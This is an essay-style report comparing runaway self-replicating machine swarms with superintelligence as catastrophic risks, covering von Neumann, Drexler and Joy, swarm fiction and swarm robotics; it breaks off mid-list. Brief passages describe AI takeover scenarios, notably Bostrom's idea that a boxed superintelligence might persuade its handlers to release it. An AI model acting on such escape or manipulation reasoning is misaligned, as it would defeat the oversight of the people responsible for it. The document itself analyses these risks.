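# Self-replicating Swarms and Superintelligence as Two Different Catastrophic Risks

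## Replicators, insect-level machines and superintelligence

Self-replicating swarms and superintelligence are two hypothetical ways in which machines could ruin the world. In the first, tiny or insect-like machines build copies of themselves out of whatever they find, the copies do the same, and the growing mass strips the Earth of living things, although none of the machines understands anything. In the second, people build an artificial mind far more capable than their own, and it pursues aims that leave little room for humans. Both fears developed in the same books and essays, and they are easy to confuse.

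A *replicator* is anything that brings about copies of itself, whether a molecule, a living cell, a program or a machine. It need not have a purpose or even be competent. A virus is a replicator although its host cell does nearly all the work of copying it. A *self-replicating swarm* is a large population of simple machines that build copies of themselves and act without central direction. The machines need only be *insect-level*, meaning they can sense, move and follow fixed or simply learned rules, but cannot form long plans or model an opponent's thinking. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal. A chess program is an agent within the game because it picks each move for its expected effect on the result.

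This report uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of *superintelligence* from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which is an intellect far superior to "the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom includes scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills among these fields. Under this definition, a superintelligence could run on one computer, a network of computers, or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom adds that a general superintelligence could take initiative and make its own plans, so it may be better to think of it as an autonomous agent than as a tool. Someone could accept the definition and still dispute this claim about what such an intellect would probably be like.

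### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could build a copy of itself despite two apparent difficulties. The first is that factories normally make things simpler than themselves. The second is that if the machine carries a complete plan of itself, the plan must presumably include a copy of the plan, which must include another copy, and so on without end.

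He imagined a reservoir in which elementary parts float in large numbers. About a dozen kinds of part are enough. Among them works a machine with four components:

- a constructor, A, which takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts;
- a copier, B, which takes a description and makes a duplicate of it;
- a controller, C, which sets A and B to work in the right order;
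- a stored description, I, which is itself an object made of the same parts and does the job of a punched tape.

Write D for the first three components together (D = A + B + C), and I(X) for the description of some machine X. When D holds I(X), the controller first has A build X. It then has B copy I(X), inserts the copy into the new X, and releases the result as an independent machine:

D + I(X) → D + I(X), and also X + I(X)

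Nothing in the scheme restricts what X may be, so let X be D itself:

D + I(D) → D + I(D), and also D + I(D)

Where there was one machine with its description, there are now two.

The machine uses the description in two ways. The constructor follows it like a blueprint, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. I(D) therefore needs to describe only the constructor, copier and controller, not itself. Without the copier, the constructor would have to build the new description by following the old one, which would then need to contain a full description of itself, and the endless regress would return. Von Neumann also insisted that D is complete before anyone forms I(D), and that attaching I(D) does not alter D, so there is "no vicious circle".

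Von Neumann saw the likeness to living things. The description works roughly like a gene, and the copier performs the basic act of heredity. If the description covers D and also a device F that plays no part in reproduction, the offspring will carry F too. A random change to the part of the description that covers F yields a machine that still reproduces but produces something different, while changes elsewhere are usually lethal. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, von Neumann considered crystal growth a trivial kind of self-reproduction and wanted machines whose offspring could inherit mutations. He also thought that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can reproduce themselves or even build something more complex.

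This establishes less about real machines than it might seem to. In the lectures published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann acknowledged that by starting from ready-made parts he had left out half the problem, possibly the more important half, which was how to make those parts out of actual molecules. He also held that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad, fast or slow, without stating the surroundings in which it operates, and he gave his own machine surroundings about as favorable as possible. *From Idea to Reality* notes that he also left out fuel, energy and self-repair. The one version he designed in detail was a pattern on a grid of squares. A single machine with its tape would have filled about 200,000 squares, and no one got even a simplified version running on a computer until 1995.

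He did establish that self-copying is logically possible and requires no understanding. The constructor follows instructions, the copier duplicates them without interpreting them, and the controller runs these steps in order. None of these components represents the machine's purpose.

### From Dyson to Joy

People worried about self-replicating machines before von Neumann developed his theory of them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) surveys warnings from every decade since the 1910s, most of the early ones in fiction. *The Rise and Fall of Humanity*, a 1970 article in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, describes hypothetical self-replicating mechanical whales that harvest the sea and would overpopulate it unless people killed off the old ones.

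Freitas and Merkle count the physicist Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the earliest scientists to voice the concern. He raised it in the third J. D. Bernal Lecture at Birkbeck College, London, on 16 May 1972, which the college printed as *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*. He defined "self-reproducing machinery" as an imitation of living function in non-living materials, with a computer program in the role of DNA and a miniature factory in the role of proteins (Today in Science History). In the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Dyson expected engineers of the next century to build a single "egg machine" whose progeny would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. He thought this would end poverty if used wisely, but that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He also suggested that people might strictly limit such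 machines on Earth, for aesthetic or ecological reasons, and use biological engineering there instead wherever they could (lecture text on the weblog Impearls, 2002).

Dyson assumed that the programs would always remain under human control. The disaster he had in mind was that foolish owners could wreck an ecosystem with machines that multiplied exactly as the owners wished.

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, named the fear and gave it its lasting form in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by machines that place molecules one at a time. He called these machines assemblers, and asked what would happen if a replicator, an assembler that could build more assemblers, escaped. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reprinted the central passage, in which Drexler described two dangers. Artificial "plants" with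 leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days. Neither would need to be intelligent, because they would win by doing what plants and bacteria already do, only better.

Drexler wrote that people who followed nanotechnology knew this as the "gray goo problem", though he has received credit for the term. He noted that the replicators need not be gray or gooey. The name was meant to show that something able to obliterate life might be less inspiring than "a single species of crabgrass", and that evolutionary success does not make a thing valuable. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Robert Freitas later offered a more technical term, "ecophagy", for the conversion of an ecosystem into replicators.

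In the book where he warned of grey goo, Drexler named both replicating assemblers and thinking machines as basic threats to people and to life on Earth. The pairing makes sense because each would outdo existing organisms, the assemblers at turning matter into copies of themselves and the thinking machines at thought. Readers remembered the grey goo, even after Drexler argued, as the news item *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported, that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines.

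Joy's essay in *Wired* in April 2000 brought the fear to a much wider readership. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, grouped robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (hypothetical robots of about a micrometre or less) share "a dangerous amplifying factor": they can copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies, so small groups or even individuals could cause mass destruction. He had spent much of his career on computer networks, where messages can also multiply out of control, but he thought the worst outcome there was a disabled machine or network, whereas self-copying things in the physical world could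 do physical damage on a large scale.

The grouping is flawed because Joy's own worries about robots mostly do not depend on copying. His unease began with a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that he found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In that passage, people hand over one decision after another to intelligent machines because the machines decide better, until society is so dependent on them that switching them off would amount to suicide. The machines do not need to multiply for this to happen. Joy also drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted that superior robots would squeeze humans out of a free market by outbidding them for matter, energy and space. Greater numbers would help the robots, but their advantage would come mainly from their superior abilities. Joy did write that an intelligent robot is only a small step from a robot species, able to make evolved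 copies of itself, which may be why he saw the two dangers as one. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accepted that self-replication posed a profound challenge, but objected to the tunnel vision of technological prophecy, which ignores society. That objection did not require separating the two dangers, so the essay left open whether the danger comes from copying or from intelligence.

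### Copying and intelligence as separate properties

This section places familiar cases on two separate scales, the ability to self-replicate and the breadth of intelligence. The placings are rough.

| Case | Ability to copy itself | Breadth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Computer virus | High, wherever it finds a computer that will run it | Practically none |
| Locust plague | High, while food lasts | Insect-level |
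| Grey goo | High, by supposition, on almost any organic matter | Insect-level or lower |
| Deep Blue | None | Chess only |
| Corporation | Weak; each new branch needs people to found and staff it | Wide, but poorly integrated |
| Superintelligence that makes no copies | Unused | Beyond the best humans in practically every field |

The locust plague shows that copying can do serious harm without thought or intent, since the damage comes from the number of insects eating. Freitas and Merkle point out that humanity has lived successfully with replicators for thousands of years, from insects down to bacteria and viruses, and they see every reason to expect that to continue. Drexler drew the opposite conclusion: "We have trouble enough controlling viruses and fruit flies." The record on natural replicators is real evidence, but it concerns replicators that evolved among rivals and predators,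 so we can infer little from it about one designed to outcompete them all, if anyone can build one.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is at the harmless end of both scales. Bostrom does not count it as a superintelligence because it was good at only one narrow thing, and even at that was not vastly better than the best humans. Corporations are a harder case because they can perform intellectual feats beyond any individual, and people sometimes cite them as superintelligences that already exist. Bostrom answers that corporations and the scientific community are too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and that they do much worse than a single person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His answer seems right, although it excludes corporations from the definition without showing that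 they are safe.

A superintelligence without copies is the most important case for Joy's argument. Bostrom thinks efficiency might favour concentrating computing power in a single super-intellect, which would lack Joy's amplifying factor, self-replication. Yet he supposes that even a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to let it out. Whether or not he is right, this route to harm depends on persuasion and planning and does not require self-replication.

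So in principle, neither self-replication nor superintelligence is necessary for catastrophe. Grey goo is dangerous only because it copies itself, since a single tiny machine could do no significant damage, but a superintelligence that could not copy itself would still pose nearly all the dangers that worried Bostrom.

The ability to self-replicate is also less clearly defined than it sounds. *Self-replicating machines and risk*, a blog post from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, compares two imaginary desktop factories. One takes in canisters of acetylene, builds small blocks from the molecules, and assembles the blocks into products. The other takes in cassettes of finished blocks and only assembles them, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. It is fairly easy to design the assembling factory so that it can copy itself, whereas the acetylene factory would need something like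 a hundred times as much mechanism to do so. But the acetylene factory is far more capable, since it can make the assembling factory and the assembling factory can't make it. It would also be much more valuable to a hostile government. The post concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a criterion for judging risk.

This goes too far. The example shows that a machine may count as a replicator only because someone else has done the difficult work, which repeats von Neumann's point about surroundings. But both factories run on supplies that a person has to buy. Grey goo, as Drexler described it, would feed on the open environment, so no one could stop it by withholding supplies. The dangerous property is therefore the ability to self-replicate from unguarded materials and energy, which is narrower than self-replication in general.

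For software, the unguarded material would be computers. Bostrom observes that once one artificial intelligence exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it, so artificial minds could quickly become very numerous. If a superintelligence made no copies of itself, the reason would be choice or circumstance more than inability. A broad enough mind made of software can copy itself with little added difficulty, but copying alone does not broaden a replicator's intelligence, even if it makes a billion copies.

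## Mechanical swarms in fiction, from "The Mechanical Mice" to Prey

Fiction writers imagined machines that reproduce long before von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. Their stories matter here because many readers first encountered the idea in them, and because many of the writers began with a mindless swarm and then put a mind in charge of it. The stories are not evidence about real machines, since a writer can make a swarm win or lose at will.

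### Breeding machines before 1941

Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin collected the early examples in their history *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), and Taylor's *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"* (2024) added several they had missed. One is an entirely optimistic proposal from 1833, in which the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler planned to abolish work with a small number of multipurpose machines powered by wind, waves and sunlight. The first machines would build the rest "without any labor or expense", and Etzler based his financial projections on a tenfold increase every year, which would turn one machine into a million in six years. Taylor notes that Etzler gave little thought to where the raw materials would come from or how so much building would affect other species.

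The English novelist Samuel Butler argued in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, that machines were evolving faster than animals and would become humanity's masters. He called for people to destroy them all. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants of an imaginary country have destroyed most of their machines. Butler answered the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover needs a bumblebee to carry its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He also compared machines to ant colonies, in which most of the ants never breed. If he was right, a population of machines can replicate even if no single machine in it can copy itself.

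Butler's machines win partly because people come to depend on them and partly because they may one day become conscious. In *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), George Eliot described unconscious machines that take over the world while doing their work, which is much closer to the danger that Drexler later named grey goo.

Few early twentieth-century writers followed her. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), factory robots rebel because a scientist has given them humanlike feelings. They can't make more robots without a secret formula for their living material, so the climax is a struggle over the document that contains it. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book on this period, likens the document to the robots' DNA. It also resembles the stored description in von Neumann's machine.

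Stories in the American pulp magazines tended to feature a single mastermind. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an artificial brain escapes from its inventor, builds giants to attack nearby towns, and deliberately makes the giants too stupid to rebel against it. In Henry Hasse's "He Who Shrank" (1936), one machine develops intelligence, takes control of the others and drives its makers off their planet. Taylor identifies this as a recurring pattern, in which a central superintelligent machine directs a collection of lesser robots.

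### "The Mechanical Mice"

Taylor puts "The Mechanical Mice" in the same group. It appeared in *Astounding Science-Fiction* in January 1941 under the name Maurice G. Hugi, though readers now usually credit it to the British writer Eric Frank Russell. Hugi was a real person and a friend of Russell's. Accounts differ on how much of the story each man wrote, and *Vacation in the Golden Age, Episode 19* (2011), a reader's account of the issue, credits Hugi with the idea.

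Dan Burman, the inventor in the story, is famous for a battery he did not invent. He confesses to a reporter that he has a device for looking into the future and copied the battery from there. He has also spent twelve years building a second machine he saw the same way, a roughly coffin-shaped box full of gears. The finished box stands in a room and whirs, but he has no idea what it is for. "I pinched the idea," he says, as quoted in ITTDB's *The Mechanical Mice*, an entry in an online catalogue of time-travel stories.

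Then watches and scientific instruments begin to disappear around the town, and people find cats with their throats cut. The box turns out to be a "Robot Mother", which sends out small machines, the mechanical mice, to steal the parts it needs to reproduce. The story compares this arrangement to a beehive with workers, warriors, a drone and a queen. Burman realizes that the machine he patiently built is terrible because it "shares with mankind the ability to propagate", and he and the reporter have to put an end to it.

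Burman's role is the cleverest part of the story. Someone has to build the first copy of a dangerous replicator, but that person doesn't have to know what he is building. Burman follows a plan he doesn't understand and produces a machine that can make more of its kind, which is the job von Neumann gave his constructor in a lecture seven years later.

It is less clear that the Robot Mother is superintelligent. It can move about, open and close its own doors and organize thefts, but none of this comes close to meeting Bostrom's definition. The comparison with bees also suggests otherwise, because a real queen bee lays eggs and does not give orders, and the workers find food by following simple rules of their own. One could read the Robot Mother as a factory with collectors attached. It certainly gives the heroes a target, since the mice cannot breed and destroying it would leave only a finite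 number of them.

### Prey

The swarms in Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) have no queen. People sometimes misremember the book's title as "Swarm", a 1982 story by Bruce Sterling with a very different argument. IEEE Spectrum's review of *Prey*, *When Robots Turn Deadly*, mentions an earlier novel about runaway nanotechnology, Will McCarthy's *Bloom* (1999), in which the all-devouring technology has nearly overrun the solar system.

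Freeman Dyson's review in The New York Review of Books gives the fullest account of the plot of Prey. Julia works for Xymos, a company developing nanobots to operate together like an army of ants. The United States Army wants them as a flying camera that an enemy would not notice. Julia's husband Jack, the narrator, writes software that coordinates large numbers of simple programs. To improve the camera, Julia builds living bacteria into the nanobots, which lets them reproduce and evolve rapidly, and loads them with Jack's newest software, which lets them learn from experience.

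That software includes PREDPREY, a program Jack wrote because large groups of simple agents tend to wander from their task. He modeled it on hungry predators, which stay fixed on their prey, and had the agents pursue their goal in the same way. No agent holds an overall plan, and the swarm's behavior emerges from many agents responding to their neighbors. The program works well enough at first, but after someone releases a swarm in the desert, it begins to prey on wildlife and multiply.

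The novel conflates two ways in which the swarm changes. Individual swarms learn, in that past events alter what they do next. The nanobots also evolve, because they reproduce with variations and the more successful ones leave more copies. Real machines might not evolve this way, but Crichton clearly wanted readers to think they would. He opened the book with a 1992 passage in which the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would probably emerge "within fifty to a hundred years" (reproduced in Thinking Christian's *Book Review*, 2005).

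The desert swarm learns, but it is still not much cleverer than an animal, and Jack exploits this. In one scene he saves his companions by having them move in unison, because he knows that the swarm's program is modeled on predators and looks for the individual that stands out from the herd. The swarm can adapt to him over several encounters, but it cannot work out what he is thinking, so it cannot tell that he is using its own rule against it.

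The humans at Xymos also do much to make the disaster possible. The *IEEE Spectrum* review points out that the engineers remove every self-limiting component to make the robots more efficient, rush to test them in the desert, and keep building more after the trouble starts. Dyson, too, thought the book was mainly about Julia, a capable woman who gambles on a risky technology because she can't face her company's failure.

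Crichton then gives this mindless plague human-level intelligence, which it acquires by taking over people rather than by evolving. When the Army drops the project, Julia tries to turn the nanobots into a medical device that can explore the body and find tumors. She tests them on herself, and they gradually take control of her mind. She then deliberately infects three colleagues. From this point on, Jack's most dangerous opponents can talk, lie and plan.

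Jack defeats the nanobots with a spray of bacteriophage, a virus that infects and kills the bacteria they depend on. Julia and the other hosts can no longer live without the nanobots, so they die too. Jack destroys what is left with fire and high explosives.

### How fast a very small machine can fly

Dyson found the story gripping but its physics impossible. Julia boasts that the nanobot camera is smaller than a red blood cell, as it must be to swim through capillaries barely wide enough for one. Yet swarms of the same nanobots chase Jack through the open air as fast as he can run. Dyson objected that air resistance rules this out, because the smaller a flyer is, the more the air's viscosity slows it. His rule of thumb was that top speed is proportional to length, and his generous upper limit for a nanobot of this size was a tenth of an inch per second.

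Stokes's law, the standard formula for the drag on a small, slow sphere, gives almost the same figure:

drag = 6πμrv

Here μ is the viscosity of air, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds, r is the radius of the sphere and v is its speed. A sphere 8 micrometres across, about the width of a red blood cell, and as dense as water weighs about 2.6 × 10⁻¹² newtons. The drag on it equals its weight at 2 millimetres per second, so a machine of that size and density pushing with a force equal to its own weight would go no faster. That is close to Dyson's tenth of an inch, which is 2.5 millimetres. To keep up with a man running at 5 metres per second, the machine would have to push with about 2,500 times its own weight.

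We can also use Dyson's rule to calculate how big the machines would have to be. Running speed is 2,000 times his limit, so a flyer that fast would need to be 2,000 times as long as a red blood cell is wide, or 16 millimetres, roughly the length of a honeybee. Dyson also concluded, without the arithmetic, that nanobots would have to be as large as insects to behave like a swarm of insects.

His second objection, about energy, is weaker. The desert swarms supposedly run on sunlight, and he wrote that the light falling on such small bodies could not power their movements even at perfect efficiency. Full sunlight delivers about 50 nanowatts to the 8-micrometre sphere, and pushing it at running speed takes at least 34, so a perfectly efficient machine could just about do it. But swimming bacteria convert only a percent or two of the energy they spend on propulsion into useful work, and a nanobot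 with losses anywhere near that large would be far too slow to catch Jack.

None of this rules out grey goo. The drag objection applies to a machine that has to chase something, whereas Drexler's replicators were supposed to spread like pollen. A light breeze of 1 metre per second would carry a nanobot 400 times faster than it could fly. The nanobot could not choose where to go, but it would have little need to if it could replicate using almost any organic matter. Crichton seems to have seen part of the problem, since in the novel the Army's camera fails because wind scatters the swarm. He then has the swarm evolve a solution, although evolution cannot change the viscosity of air.

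Dyson did not think the errors spoiled the warning. He compared *Prey* with *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's 1957 novel about the last survivors of a nuclear war, which was wrong in almost every technical detail and still persuaded the world that nuclear war meant death. He took Crichton's message to be that irresponsible use of biological knowledge could be just as deadly. In Dyson's view, the danger came from knowledge rather than from any particular gadget such as a nanobot.

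That reading fits the plot rather well. Crichton's nanobots breed only because Julia added bacteria, and they die when the bacteria do. They are half machine and half *green goo*, the name for a runaway replicator made of living or modified biological matter. But Dyson's reading also moves the subject away from machines altogether, and he used the rest of the review to continue an argument with Bill Joy. When the two debated at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Dyson answered with the history of gene splicing. Biologists voluntarily halted those experiments for ten months in the 1970s, agreed on rules that forbade the most dangerous ones, and carried on, with no serious harm to health in the next twenty-five years. The example is encouraging, but those biologists belonged to a small profession, knew one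 another and, unlike Julia, were not racing to sell a product.

### Swarms that do better without a mind

Unlike Crichton, other writers asked whether a swarm would gain anything from intelligence. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov came close to this question in "Crabs on the Island" (1958). An inventor releases a single self-replicating metal crab on a desert island with a supply of metals to feed on. He hopes that competition among its descendants will breed better weapons, and it does. The crabs attack one another for materials, and larger, more dangerous forms appear. One of these eventually kills the inventor, without any plan or grudge, for the valuable metal in his false teeth.

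The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem made the full argument in *The Invincible* (1964). A heavily armed spaceship of that name lands on a desert planet to find out what happened to its sister ship. The sister ship's crew are dead, although they had plenty of food, and there are signs that they had lost their minds. The cause is a black cloud of tiny metal machines, each about the size of a fly and almost harmless by itself. When threatened, the machines gather in enormous numbers and produce a magnetic field that wipes the memory of any human or robot caught in it, leaving the victims as helpless as infants.

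One of the ship's scientists works out a history for them. Millions of years earlier, a vessel from another civilization came down on the planet. Its makers died, but their robots survived and went on repairing and rebuilding themselves. Different kinds competed for energy and materials. The large, clever machines needed a great deal of both and lost to small ones that ran on sunlight and could do very little on their own. A similar contest in Dneprov's story produced bigger machines, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the surroundings each author chose. Dneprov's crabs lived on scattered lumps of metal that a strong crab could take from a weak one, but no machine can hoard sunlight that way.

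Lem also makes intelligence a weakness in the fighting. The crew send out their best weapon, the Cyclops, a robot vehicle with an antimatter cannon. The cloud scrambles its electronic brain, and the crew have to destroy it when it comes back towards the ship. Later an officer named Rohan crosses the cloud's territory on foot to look for missing men. He survives because a device disguises his brain activity, so the machines react to him as they would to someone whose mind they have already erased.

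This argument about evolution is plausible but narrow. Having a mind has drawbacks, and where they outweigh the benefits, simpler designs will spread. That doesn't mean the cloud could defeat a thinking opponent anywhere else. Lem's cloud is unbeatable in the surroundings where it evolved, but the machines never leave their planet or try to. They win in the sense that the humans go home. The humans have weapons that might sterilize the place, but they decide that using them isn't worth it.

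Lem returned to the subject in "The Upside-Down Evolution", a mock essay in *One Human Minute* (1986) in which he pretends to have read a military history from the next century. This time people build the swarm on purpose. Weapons have become so expensive that even rich states can afford only a few, and anything large is an easy target for a nuclear strike. Weapon designers have been trying to imitate human intelligence, but they realize that most of a soldier's work doesn't require it, and that insects have thrived for hundreds of millions of years with tiny nervous systems. So the armies of the future consist of "synsects", synthetic insects that are cheap, scattered and too numerous to bomb. The title refers to military evolution reversing the course of evolution on Earth, which eventually produced large brains.

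Lem is troubled most that nobody can tell when such a war has begun. A failed harvest, an epidemic or a run of strange weather might be an attack by a rival's synsects or just bad luck. The synsects understand nothing about this. The states that built them do the planning, at least at first, but the essay leaves it doubtful whether their planning still matters much once they cannot identify an enemy.

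Sterling's "Swarm" (1982) is about living creatures, not machines, but it makes the most direct case against intelligence. Simon Afriel, a scientist and agent for a faction of genetically altered humans, visits an alien nest inside an asteroid. Its creatures belong to specialized castes and run the nest by chemical signals, without thought. Afriel plans to learn the signals, steal genetic material and breed a race of obedient workers for his own people. Some of the nest's inhabitants turn out to be descended from intelligent species that once tried something similar.

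The nest then produces a brain, an enormous creature of yet another caste that calls itself Swarm and speaks to Afriel in his own language. Swarm tells him that intelligence does not help a species survive in the long run. Intelligent species expand, interfere with everything and disappear within a few thousand years, while the nest has lasted for millions. The nest therefore grows a mind only when an intelligent species threatens it, and lets that mind die when the danger has passed. Swarm intends to breed humans as a new caste of servants, and it expects humanity to disappear as the others did.

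The plot undermines this striking speech, since the nest would have no reason to keep the ability to produce intelligence if intelligence were useless for survival. In "Swarm", a mind is too great a burden to maintain in quiet times but indispensable against an opponent who has one. This claim is much weaker and more believable than the one readers usually take from the story.

### Where the direction comes from

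The table compares the five main stories. Dates are of first publication, except for Lem's essay, which is given the date of *One Human Minute*.

| Story | Source of direction | How it adapts | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Mechanical Mice" (1941) | A mother machine that sends out workers | By building specialized workers and warriors, as a hive does | Burman and the reporter have to destroy the mother |
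| *The Invincible* (1964) | Simple rules in each unit, with no center | By evolution over millions of years | Nothing; the humans give up the planet |
| "Swarm" (1982) | Chemical signals, and a temporary mind in an emergency | By growing new castes and absorbing other species | Nothing by the end of the story |
| "The Upside-Down Evolution" (1986) | Built-in instincts that human designers chose | Through redesign by rival states | Nothing; people cannot even be sure that it is attacking |
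| *Prey* (2002) | A program modeled on predators, then infected humans | By learning and by rapid evolution | Bacteriophage, fire and explosives |

Only *The Invincible* has a swarm that stays mindless throughout and is still a match for people. "The Mechanical Mice" has a central machine that may or may not think. Sterling's swarm grows a mind and Crichton's uses several human ones, in each case when it has to deal with people who are planning against it. In Lem's essay, the minds belong to the governments that order the weapons.

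One reason for this is that a villain who can talk makes a better scene than a cloud of metal flies, but I don't think it's the only reason.

Jack's trick of moving in unison and Rohan's disguise both work because a rule-following swarm keeps following its rules even after someone has discovered them. To keep such a swarm dangerous to clever opponents, an author has to give it either overwhelming numbers, as Lem did, or someone to think for it.

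The endings also depend on whether the swarm has a part it cannot do without. The mice need their mother to breed. Crichton's nanobots have no leader, but they all rely on the same bacteria, so a single virus is enough to kill them. Lem's metal flies have no leader and no common weakness that the crew can find, so killing some of them achieves very little. Having no center protects a swarm only if its members share no other point of failure. Engineers have since built swarms of simple robots, which are a better guide than any novel to how much such machines can do without a center.

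## What a swarm of simple machines can do

Real groups can coordinate without any member having an overall plan, as the fictional swarm in *Prey* does. Ants find food this way, and engineers have copied the method in software and robots.

### How ants find the shorter path

Ants begin by searching more or less at random. An ant that finds food carries some of it home and lays a trail of pheromone, a scent that other ants tend to follow. Those ants find the food and add their own scent. Théraulaz, in *The organization of traffic in ant colonies*, calls this positive feedback, since a trail becomes more attractive the more ants use it. The scent evaporates, so the trail fades once the food runs out and ants stop renewing it. Some species mark the trail in both directions. Argentine ants do, but returning ants lay longer and more frequent marks (Aron and Pasteels, 1989, *Spatial Organisation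 in the Argentine Ant Iridomyrmex humilis Mayr*).

A swarm following these rules can also find the shorter of two paths. Pour la Science (2000) describes an experiment in which Argentine ants could reach food by two routes, one twice as long as the other. The ants settled on the shorter route within minutes, without any ant needing to compare the two.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 ants leave the nest every minute and come to a fork. The short branch takes one minute each way and the long branch takes two. Each ant comes home by the branch it took and adds one unit of scent to that branch when it arrives. A tenth of the scent evaporates every minute. If the short branch carries S units and the long branch L units, let the share of departing ants that take the short branch be

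(10 + S)² / [(10 + S)² + (10 + L)²]

The 10s give an ant some chance of taking a branch with no scent on it. The squares make the ants' preference grow faster than the scent.

At first neither branch has any scent, so the ants split evenly. After two minutes, the first ten ants on the short branch are home, while the first ten on the long branch have just reached the food. Only the short branch has scent, so 80 percent of the ants now leaving take it.

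| Minute | Scent on short branch | Scent on long branch | Share of ants taking short branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 48 | 19 | 80% |
| 10 | 97 | 25 | 90% |
| 20 | 156 | 19 | 97% |

The share reaches 89 percent in the third minute, then falls as the first ants return by the long branch. But by then the short branch has much more scent, and after about ten minutes the scent on the long branch evaporates faster than the few ants still using that branch can renew it.

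The result depends on the squares. If ants chose in simple proportion to the scent, the short branch would lose its early lead and traffic would go back to an even split, because once the flow is steady, as many ants return by each branch every minute as set out along it, whatever its length.

The same rule can also trap the colony in a bad choice. If only the long branch is open at first, its scent builds up to 200 units. When the short branch opens, only about one ant every 22 minutes takes it, and most of each ant's scent evaporates before the next ant arrives. Real ants have other habits that help them choose well. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that colonies of *Lasius niger*, the black garden ant, systematically chose the shorter path, and that U-turns contributed much more to this than marking the trail in both directions.

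Ants can use such rules on a very large scale. *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* (Couzin and Franks, 2002) reports that a colony of the army ant *Eciton burchelli* has up to 200,000 foragers and transports more than 3,000 prey items an hour. In the paper's model, the ants' individual movement rules produce separate lanes, which reduce congestion.

### Flocking rules and layered reflexes

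Animals can also coordinate without leaving any marks. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of each one, so he had every simulated bird, or "boid", react to what it perceived around it. Lawlor, in *Boids*, a set of lecture notes, gives the three rules:

- separation: steer away from a neighbor that is too close;
- alignment: adjust your velocity towards the average velocity of your neighbors;
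- cohesion: move towards the average position of your neighbors.

The program combines the three adjustments for each boid and repeats the calculation at every step. The boids turn and travel together, although no boid has any information about the flock as a whole. The rules keep the flock together but don't give it a goal, so a programmer who wants it to go somewhere has to add one.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks applied a similar idea inside a single robot. Robots at the time usually built a model of their surroundings, used it to plan, and only then acted. Brooks instead stacked simple behaviors in layers that all ran at once. In his robot Allen, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the second made the robot wander, and the third used sonar to look for distant places and head towards them. As How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* explains, the software added the third layer's heading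 to the movements the avoidance layer called for, so Allen did not always go where the third layer directed it. The third layer therefore measured how far and in what direction the robot had moved, and sent corrections.

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described a series of such robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. They needed no central model of the world because they could keep sensing it directly. Brooks thought that moving and perceiving were the hard part of intelligence, since they had taken far longer to evolve than reasoning. Lem's fictional weapon designers used much the same argument when they replaced soldiers with synthetic insects.

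*Brooks*, a set of lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, objects that memory, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts, and therefore representations. This is a fair objection to building a whole mind from reflexes, but Brooks's claim was narrower than his title suggests. In a later statement quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but accepted partial models of the world. A robot like Allen can avoid a chair without a concept of one, but it could not use a warning that someone will lock the office tomorrow.

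### A thousand Kilobots

In 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard tested how well simple rules would work in a group of 1,024 real robots called Kilobots. Each was a few centimetres across and moved by vibrating on three stiff legs. A Kilobot could exchange infrared messages with others up to 10 centimetres away. It could estimate their distance from the signal strength, but it could not detect their direction.

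Every robot received the same program, including a picture of the shape to form. A person then placed four specially programmed "seed" robots next to the crowd to mark where the shape should start. From there the process ran as follows:

1. The seeds sent out a number, and it went up by one each time a robot passed it on, so higher numbers meant greater distance from the seeds.
2. By comparing its number with its neighbors' numbers, a robot could tell whether it was on the outer edge of the crowd and free to move.
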